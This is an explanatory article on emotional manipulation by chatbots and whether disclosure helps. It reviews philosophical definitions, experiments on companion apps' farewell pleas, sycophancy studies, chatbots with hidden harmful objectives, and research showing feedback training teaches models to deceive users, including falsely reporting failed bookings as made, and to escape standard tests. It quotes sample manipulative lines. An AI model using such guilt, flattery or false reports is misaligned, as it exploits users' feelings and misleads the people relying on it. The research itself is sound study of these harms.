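# Emotional manipulation by conversational AI, and whether disclosure protects users

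## What counts as emotional manipulation by a chatbot?

Conversational AI is software that holds a conversation in ordinary language, by text or voice. People use general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for company as well as for recipes and essays. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product built around a lasting personal relationship with the user, in which a named character plays the part of a friend or partner over weeks or years. Both kinds of product can influence users, sometimes through guilt, pride or the fear of losing someone. Emotional manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's feelings rather than by giving reasons the person could weigh. One proposed safeguard is disclosure, which means telling users that they are talking to a machine, how its developers trained it, or what its operator wants it to achieve. How much disclosure could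 do depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Developers first train a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. The model learns facts, styles and ways of dealing with people from that text. Novels contain plenty of manipulation, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), so a model can learn to imitate it. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to shape how it behaves. In one common form of fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters approve. A company that builds a product on the model then writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt may set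 a personality or a commercial goal, and users normally do not see it. Many products also store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model, so it can mention, for example, a funeral that the user described days earlier.

### Four replies to one message

Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that money is tight and she plans to cancel her £10-a-month subscription. The operator wants her to stay.

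The chatbot could reply that the yearly plan works out at six pounds a month. This is persuasion in the narrow sense used in *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), because it gives her a reason she can reflect on and evaluate. The chatbot could instead remind her that she said the evening conversations helped her through her divorce, and ask whether she would miss them. This is an emotional appeal, but the feelings are relevant to her decision because missing the conversations is a real drawback of cancelling.

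Another reply might be, "After all the evenings we've had, you'd drop me over ten pounds?" This is manipulation because it makes her feel guilty without helping her judge whether the subscription is worth the money. Staying is the quickest way to stop feeling guilty. Finally, the chatbot could deceive her by causing a false belief, for example by telling her that cancelling will erase her saved conversations tonight when the operator keeps them for a year.

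Susser and colleagues, like Carroll and colleagues, treat deception as one of several forms of manipulation. Manipulation can also rely on true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

The line between emotional appeal and manipulation is harder to draw. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information, yet they are not obviously manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, and that an emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation. By that test, regret is a suitable response to losing something useful, but guilt towards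 a subscription service is not. Yet if the woman in the example believes that her companion can be hurt, her guilt will seem fitting to her. Anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, intentions or a mind to something that is not human, makes this line harder to draw for companion chatbots than for most products.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They give the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that summer evenings bring more customers, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they see what she is doing and make up their own minds. If she threatens to sack them, she is coercing them. They have only one acceptable option, but they still understand their position. Manipulation, on this account, influences people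 without their understanding how.

Two cases about martinis show where Susser and colleagues draw the line. In one, friends who know that you ought not to drink parade martinis in front of you. You know why you are tempted, and if you drink, the choice is yours. In the other, friends who want you to stay sober share articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues call only the second case manipulation, even though these friends steered you towards what you yourself think best. They argue that once people notice an influence, they can weigh it like any other consideration. They accept that an undisguised guilt trip is therefore not manipulation. In their view, someone who recognises it and gives in was either coerced by pressure she could not resist or acted on a bad reason.

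The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that "hidden" is too hard to define. If a government prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that people can guess roughly why the warnings are there, and that this is enough. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated. In that example, the purpose must not be hidden. A chatbot can still have a hidden purpose even if its operator plainly labels it as a machine.

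Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks the whole account is mistaken. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear". His tactic is not hidden, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to have doubts about her plan not to have children.

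Klenk also gives an argument that doesn't depend on such examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating once the buyer sees through him, even though his behavior hasn't changed. Victims who might have noticed the trick begin to look responsible for it, and policymakers get an excuse to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues have a partial reply, because they separately define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's trick can fit that definition even when it fails. This reply helps less with Janice, whose father succeeds without hiding what he does.

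Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than hiddenness. On his account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used shows that person any reasons to do so. This definition is broad enough to cover parents who steer small children without explaining themselves. Klenk accepts that, since he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

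Noggle reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his 2025 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, as when someone falls for a trick, or a choice against one's own better judgement, as when someone gives in to nagging. Someone who gives in to nagging need not be fooled about anything. Whether pressure always works by getting people to act against their better judgement is still disputed.

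If manipulation must be hidden, then full disclosure ends it by definition, but if Klenk or Noggle is right, it can survive disclosure. Part of this disagreement is about what the word "manipulation" means, since nobody denies that Janice stays at home. The factual question is how much influence remains once people can see it, and there is some reason to expect that some does. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws partly on interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI. One of them described a companion that would abruptly produce lines such as "Don't abandon me". This user found the lines forced and sometimes had the software generate a different reply, but then felt bad for having ignored the first one. Another complained to ChatGPT that its flattery could "seduce me into thinking of resubscribing". Both people had noticed the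 influence and still felt it, though these few selected excerpts don't show how common the experience is.

The definition researchers choose also affects what they test. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and the chatbot in its experiment was given such an objective. Disclosure can reveal much more in that case than when a companion chatbot openly begs a user to stay.

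### Manipulation by a system without clear intentions

Janice's father meant to make her feel guilty. When a chatbot guilt-trips a user, perhaps nobody at the company chose to use guilt, and it is doubtful that the software intends anything as a person does. Carroll and colleagues address this by breaking manipulation into the four criteria of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way, roughly, when doing so increases the reward it receives during training. Carroll and colleagues make this more precise with a causal diagram, in which arrows connect the system's actions, the user's state and the reward. If a path leads from an action through the user's state to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state. For example, if developers reward a companion chatbot for long conversations, a guilt-inducing reply increases the reward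 by making the user reluctant to leave, which prolongs the conversation. The chatbot might still never learn to exploit this if it has too little training or data.

Intent is meant to distinguish a pattern of behaviour from an accident. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status. One possible test is whether the system adapts when circumstances change. If a chatbot switches to flattery when guilt stops working on a user, and keeps the conversation going just as long, that looks like planning, whereas a single reproachful reply could be chance. Carroll and colleagues concede that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

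Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues lean towards the hidden-influence account, in which a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and one who knows and does not agree is being coerced. But they note that a user may be unaware of the system's decision procedure, of its training, or even that a system is operating at all, and that it is unclear which kind of ignorance counts. This matters for disclosure because a notice can remove one kind and leave the others in place.

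One way to assess harm is to compare how a person fares with how she would have fared without the system's action. This is difficult because people change anyway, and someone has to judge which changes are bad. For example, when a country makes organ donation the default, registrations rise largely through inertia, and many people would call that a benefit.

These criteria allow an investigator to examine a chatbot's training set-up and pattern of behaviour without first settling whether it means what it writes. Sometimes the question of machine intent does not arise, because the intention belongs to the people who wrote the chatbot's instructions. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), the chatbot had instructions to change people's minds about a policy and not to reveal that goal.

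### ELIZA

People were ready to treat a program as a confidant long before language models existed. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which many regard as the first chatbot. He meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, according to Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024). The program searched the user's sentence for key words, used a rule tied to the key word to break the sentence up, and assembled a reply from the pieces (Weizenbaum, 1966). If a user typed that she was very unhappy these days, the reply might be a question about how long she had been very unhappy these days.

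Users still confided in ELIZA, and some wanted to be alone when they did, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was a computer program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

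ELIZA had no reward to pursue and no hidden aim, so by the criteria of Carroll and colleagues it was hardly manipulating the woman typing to it. Her response was her own, and knowing that ELIZA was a program did not prevent it. Early on, in a passage that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA shows "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and he saw a danger in that.

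### How to read the experiments

The story about the secretary describes only one person. To find out what a disclosure does, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups and had each person talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw the chatbot's aim and instructions. Because the assignment was random, the groups differed at the start only by chance. Otherwise, the chatbot might have less effect on people who read warnings only because suspicious people are more likely to read them.

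Studies usually measure belief shift, the change in a person's rating of a statement from before a conversation to after it. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points in the group with no disclosure and 6.3 points in the group that saw the aim and instructions. The difference between the groups estimates the disclosure's effect. Belief shift is a narrow measure, though, because it covers only what people report within minutes of a conversation. A guilt trip that keeps someone online for another hour may not change any of her ratings.

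To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert such gaps into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In this experiment the gap, after statistical adjustment, was 6.77 points and d was 0.25, which implies a spread of about 27 points. A common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other only about 57 times in 100. The disclosure cut the average shift in half, but its effect was small relative to the spread of individual scores.

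The 6.77-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 4.36 to 9.19. An experiment that finds no clear difference is harder to interpret, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Researchers who want to show that a disclosure has almost no effect therefore set a margin in advance, in this case 3.7 points, and test whether the data rule out any larger effect.

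## How do chatbots play on users' emotions, and how well does it work?

Companion chatbots often answer a goodbye with a message that makes it harder to leave, and in experiments these messages keep people talking, at least for another minute or so. Julian De Freitas, who directs the Ethical Intelligence Lab at Harvard Business School, documented this with his co-authors. They measured the effect by counting what people typed after saying goodbye. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the abstract of an online talk De Freitas gave in April 2026, describes the project, which combines a study of how often users say goodbye, an audit of popular apps and a series of experiments.

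### Goodbyes on companion apps

Many users say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would with a friend. In three datasets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and people were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations. A farewell is useful to a company that wants people to spend more time in its app, because the user is about to leave but can still read another message.

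The researchers tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user for four rounds of messages, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently sorted all 1,200 by tactic.

Manipulative replies followed 59% of the goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The widely reported figure of 37% is the average for these five apps. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, produced none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. "The number was much, much larger than any of us had anticipated," De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

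Four rounds of small talk with a simulated stranger is a narrow test. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so other characters might have given different rates. The audit also doesn't show whether anyone at these companies wanted such replies. But Flourish's record suggests that a companion chatbot can respond to a goodbye without trying to keep the user from leaving.

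The table lists the six tactics the researchers identified. The quoted lines are the ones they later tested in experiments, and the last two columns give results from those experiments. The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

| Tactic | Line used in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
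|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
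| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraining the user in role-play | "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Carrying on as if there had been no goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |
| Neutral farewell, for comparison | A polite or plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |

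### Do the tactics keep people talking?

More than 3,300 American adults took part in the experiments. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then instructed everyone, on screen, to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie replied with one of the five manipulative lines or a neutral goodbye, chosen at random. People could then press a button to end the conversation or go on chatting for up to ten minutes.

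After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and few wrote anything more. All five manipulative lines made people stay longer, send more messages and type more words. The hint about "one more thing" had by far the largest effect. People who saw it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, which is the source of the researchers' figure of up to 14 times more engagement. Effect sizes for messages sent ranged from 0.43 for the claim of being hurt to 1.31 for the hint.

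The multiple is so large partly because the comparison group did almost nothing. The most effective line added about 80 seconds to the conversation. Participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to on screen, and people with their own reason to leave might be less patient. Still, because the researchers assigned the lines at random, the lines must have caused the extra messages.

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them after the chat how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a tactic raises a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling also stay longer. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the hint. For every tactic, people who felt angrier sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which fits people sending a quick retort.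 Enjoyment explained none of the effects. This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers randomised the lines and not the feelings, and people reported their feelings only after they had finished chatting.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the result for curiosity. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship with the chatbot.

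Guilt did not explain the effect either, though many of the lines seem designed to produce it. The researchers had doubted that a single short chat could make anyone feel guilty towards a chatbot, and the experiment did not test how the same lines would affect someone who had talked to a companion chatbot regularly for a long time. People may have felt some obligation even towards Jessie. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept typing after a manipulative line. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. One participant responded to repeated pleas by telling the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

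The newest account of the research, from Harvard VPAL, adds that people who perceived manipulative intent behind the message were less inclined to stay out of curiosity. This matters for disclosure because, if it holds up, a user who recognises "one more thing" as a hook has some protection against it. It is less clear that recognition would help against a plea that works through politeness or anger.

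Manipulative farewells can also turn users against a company. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated what they would do as its users. The role-played restraint and the claim of being hurt made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally liable. The hint did not differ from a plain goodbye on any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative. Real customers may behave differently from people reading a few lines of text. But if the pattern holds, market pressure would push companies to drop the first two farewells and keep the hint, which is the most effective.

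### Flattery

People did not enjoy the conversation more when Jessie tried to keep them from leaving. They do like flattery, which can influence them throughout a conversation, not just at the end. AI systems tend to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people who ask for personal advice.

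The researchers first gave 11 language models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or planned to do, and counted how often the models approved. On general requests for advice, the models approved of the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. For a harder test, the researchers selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When users mentioned deceit, illegal acts or other harmful behaviour, the models approved in 47% of cases.

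For the general questions and the harmful acts, these rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions. The researchers report that other ways of counting lead to the same conclusion. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced the models involved.

Cheng and colleagues tested how the flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum, again one where readers had found the author at fault. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. On a seven-point scale, those who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2.0 points more in the right in one experiment and 1.5 points more in the other. They were also less willing to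 apologise or put things right, by 1.4 and 1.0 points.

The third experiment came closer to ordinary use. For a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,713 people and kept those who could recall a conflict of their own that resembled one of four examples, such as leaving someone out. The final 800 discussed their conflict with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half the chatbots had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the flattering version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. These effects are smaller than those for imaginary quarrels, as one might expect when people already have firm views about what happened.

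We can't tell from this gap how much flattery makes people worse, because nobody talked to a neutral chatbot. Some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that neutral replies are hard to write, since participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. They also measured people's intentions just after one conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised. The messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel provide some behavioural evidence. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

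Participants preferred the chatbot that took their side. They rated its replies as 9% to 15% better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair", and the preprint reports that people praised the flattering chatbot's objectivity about as often as the critical one's. Companies train models partly on users' approval, so preferences like these can make later models more flattering.

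On Klenk's definition, a chatbot that approves of whatever the user did, regardless of the reasons for and against, is a fairly clear case of manipulation. On the hidden-influence account, it matters that users took the approval for an impartial verdict. The flattering chatbot could also be described as a one-sided advocate, since its replies did contain arguments, but they mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which people need to judge a quarrel.

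Cheng and colleagues also varied the reply's style and its stated author. A warm, chatty style influenced people's judgement of the quarrel no more than a machine-like one. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but its flattery affected them just as much.

### Chatbots with a hidden objective

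In both lines of research so far, users can see the influence, even if they misread it. A chatbot can also have instructions to steer people towards a particular choice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people, who worked through three imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision offered one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were ways of coping such as blaming oneself or withdrawing. People rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again.

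The researchers used three chatbots. One was instructed to help the user, one had a hidden objective of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same kind of objective plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. In emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to either manipulative chatbot and in 13% after talking to the helpful one. In financial decisions, the rate was about 60% for the manipulative chatbots. For the helpful chatbot, the paper gives 28% in the results and 36% in the abstract, both far below 60%.

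The list of strategies did not make the third chatbot more successful overall. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough and that an operator needs no expertise in manipulation. That may be right, but with only about 40 people for each combination of chatbot and type of decision, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. In the financial scenarios, participants' ratings moved somewhat further when the chatbot had the strategies.

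When the third chatbot could choose among strategies, it mostly used pleasant ones. In emotional scenarios, nearly half its messages tried to make the user feel good, and only about 5% tried to induce guilt. Its approach was closer to the flattery in Cheng's experiments than to the pleading of the companion apps, which may also help explain why few people noticed the manipulation. More than three quarters of participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In their feedback, 13% to 29% of those with financial decisions mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 8% to 10% of those with emotional ones. The researchers never asked about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

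The decisions were hypothetical and nobody stood to lose money, which probably made it easier to go along with bad advice. But the researchers screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable, so the figures may understate the risk for those people.

### Other ways to hold or steer a user

Experiments have tested only a few of the tactics that a chatbot could use. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, lists 37 "dark patterns", meaning deceptive or manipulative design choices that can work against users' interests. Joshi and colleagues collected patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and other products, kept those that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples. The list shows what is possible, including some patterns for which the report has no example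 yet, but does not measure how common each pattern is or how well it works.

The patterns fall into five groups: data collection, misleading information, prolonged engagement, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend money. Joshi and colleagues put guilt-inducing farewells and sycophancy in the emotional group, along with what they call playacting, such as a companion describing a film it "watched" and what it "liked" about it. Some users want this, and the researchers object mainly to making it the default. The pretence can make later pressure more effective, because a plea not to leave works best on users who half believe the chatbot is a person.

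Besides prolonging conversations, emotional cues can draw out private information and sell subscriptions. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta's AI assistant that they had a secret, it promised, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." Company staff may read such conversations, so the promise encourages people to share private information in the mistaken belief that it is confidential. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies", according to a complaint that the report cites. When the user could not open them, the chatbot replied that maybe someday they would "upgrade to the pro version together". This uses curiosity and affection to sell a subscription.

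General-purpose assistants also appeal to users' curiosity. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", which hold back information as Jessie's "one more thing" does. Users can want the missing information without being attached to the chatbot, and the farewell experiments suggest that five minutes of conversation is enough. Whether such a teaser is manipulation or an ordinary offer of help depends on the case. A follow-up question about room sizes, for example, is reasonable when someone wants advice on furniture.

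Even a safeguard's design can encourage users to stay. After a long session, ChatGPT shows some users a message suggesting a break. In the version that Joshi and colleagues reproduce, "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to leave is a line of plain text that reads "This was helpful". Replika gives users items for their companion if they log in every day of the week.

Two patterns on the list would be especially troubling for people who rely on a companion. One is targeting users when they are vulnerable, such as by showing an ad just after someone describes a bereavement. The other is demanding payment to keep something the user already has, such as a companion's memories. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that chatbot companies do either, but they note how much leverage the second would give. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user described the retirement as "a slow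 motion death of a 2-year bond".

### Loneliness and dependence

The experiments with Jessie, the flattering chatbot and the hidden objectives all measured effects within a single session, but loneliness and emotional dependence develop over months. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user or is hard to give up. There is less evidence on these two effects, and some of it favours the chatbots.

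*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which De Freitas co-wrote, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. This is consistent with his work on farewells, because the same app can comfort a user and then make it awkward to leave, and a user who feels better has more reason to stay. But relief right after a conversation doesn't show how regular use affects a person's friendships.

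A 21-day trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano comes closer to answering that question. They studied 183 people, some of whom used Replika, and found no overall effect on social health. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks with a companion chatbot will usually damage someone's social life, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. With two groups of about 90, a trial would usually detect an effect size of 0.4 but would miss one of 0.2 most of the time. An average can also hide a minority who become dependent while others benefit.

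Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fang and co-authors as evidence that extensive use can increase loneliness and deepen dependence. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have had more time and reason to chat. Randomly assigning people to different amounts of use would separate the two explanations, but researchers who suspected harm would find it hard to justify asking people to become heavy users.

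The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) concludes that there is little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm at the population level. It attributes this partly to how new the technology is, and notes growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with such harm.

The gravest harms appear in individual cases, and Joshi and colleagues collect several from news reports and court filings. A Meta chatbot repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man that he was talking to a real woman and gave him an address where he could visit her. The episode reportedly ended in tragedy. A chatbot convinced another man for weeks that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, allege in a lawsuit that a chatbot presented his suicidal thoughts as legitimate.

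Cases like these can show that a chatbot produced a dangerous message, because the conversation is on record. They rarely show what would have happened without it, and they don't show how many other users are at risk. Unlike most of the others, the 76-year-old was apparently misled about whether he was talking to a machine, a difference that matters for disclosure.

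## What makes a chatbot behave this way?

A saved conversation shows what a chatbot wrote but not why it wrote it. For their 2025 working paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and his co-authors sent goodbyes to six apps and sorted the replies, but they did not establish what caused those replies.

A chatbot might write "You're leaving already?", a line from the audit, because people write such things, because raters or users approved of similar replies, or because its developer trained it to be warm. Its instructions might describe a clingy character, or its stored notes might mention that the user is often lonely. The company might also earn more when people stay. Several of these explanations can be true at once, since a model can pick up a phrase at one stage of training and become more or less likely to use it later.

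### Human writing

A chatbot may respond to a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" even if nobody has tried to make it clingy. Language models learn to predict human writing, and a host might say the same thing to a departing guest, who would usually take it as a compliment.

Designers wrote the playful remarks of older voice assistants by hand. In current chatbots, human-like cues come mostly from the training text, according to *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites a 2022 analysis by Gros, Li and Yu, which found that a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained claims that would make a machine sound human, such as having cried at a film. One of the paper's own examples of human-like output, "I feel lonely when you're not around", resembles the pleas of the companion apps.

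Learning from human writing explains how a chatbot can produce such a line, but not how often it does. All six apps in the audit use language models, yet manipulative replies were common on PolyBuzz and absent on Flourish, so some other difference between the apps must explain the gap. Later training is one possible cause, because it can make a chatbot more or less human-like. Akbulut and colleagues note that most general-purpose assistants learn to deny having feelings, but that training for other qualities, such as helpfulness, can accidentally add human-like cues.

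### Training on approval

Fine-tuning a model on people's approval can make it manipulative even if the developer only wants replies that people like. A model picks its words partly at random, so some of its replies to a lonely user will be a little more flattering than others. If users give those replies a thumbs-up slightly more often, training makes similar replies more likely. The next round of training starts from the altered model, some of whose replies flatter even more, and the process repeats.

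Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how large the shift can be. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies a rater would prefer. It gives each reply a score, r. Training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies while keeping it fairly close to the original model. In the idealised case,

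new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard the developer pushes. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β at 1, agreement rises to 40% of replies, and with β at 2 it rises to 65%. But a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time with β at 1. A modest preference among raters therefore has the most effect where the original model could go either way.

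The formula applies to any kind of reply, including a plea not to leave. Shapira and colleagues tested it on sycophancy in computer experiments with several models and datasets. They found that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that optimising for those scores changed behaviour in every set-up they tried.

Before there was a theory of this kind, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a chatbot on user feedback could lead it to manipulate and deceive users. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that almost always behaved acceptably before this training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another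 setting, where its booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect this behaviour. The obvious remedies were also unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to improve the chatbot's behaviour. When another model filtered harmful examples out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

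The experiment's main weakness is that no real users took part. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward such replies. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Less than six months later, a ChatGPT update provided evidence from real users.

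### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it was calling them geniuses and praising bad ideas. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

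OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had first given a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

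OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and its tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. But the trial measured approval and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

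Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic. If so, the new thumbs-up signal can't be the whole cause, because OpenAI added it only in April.

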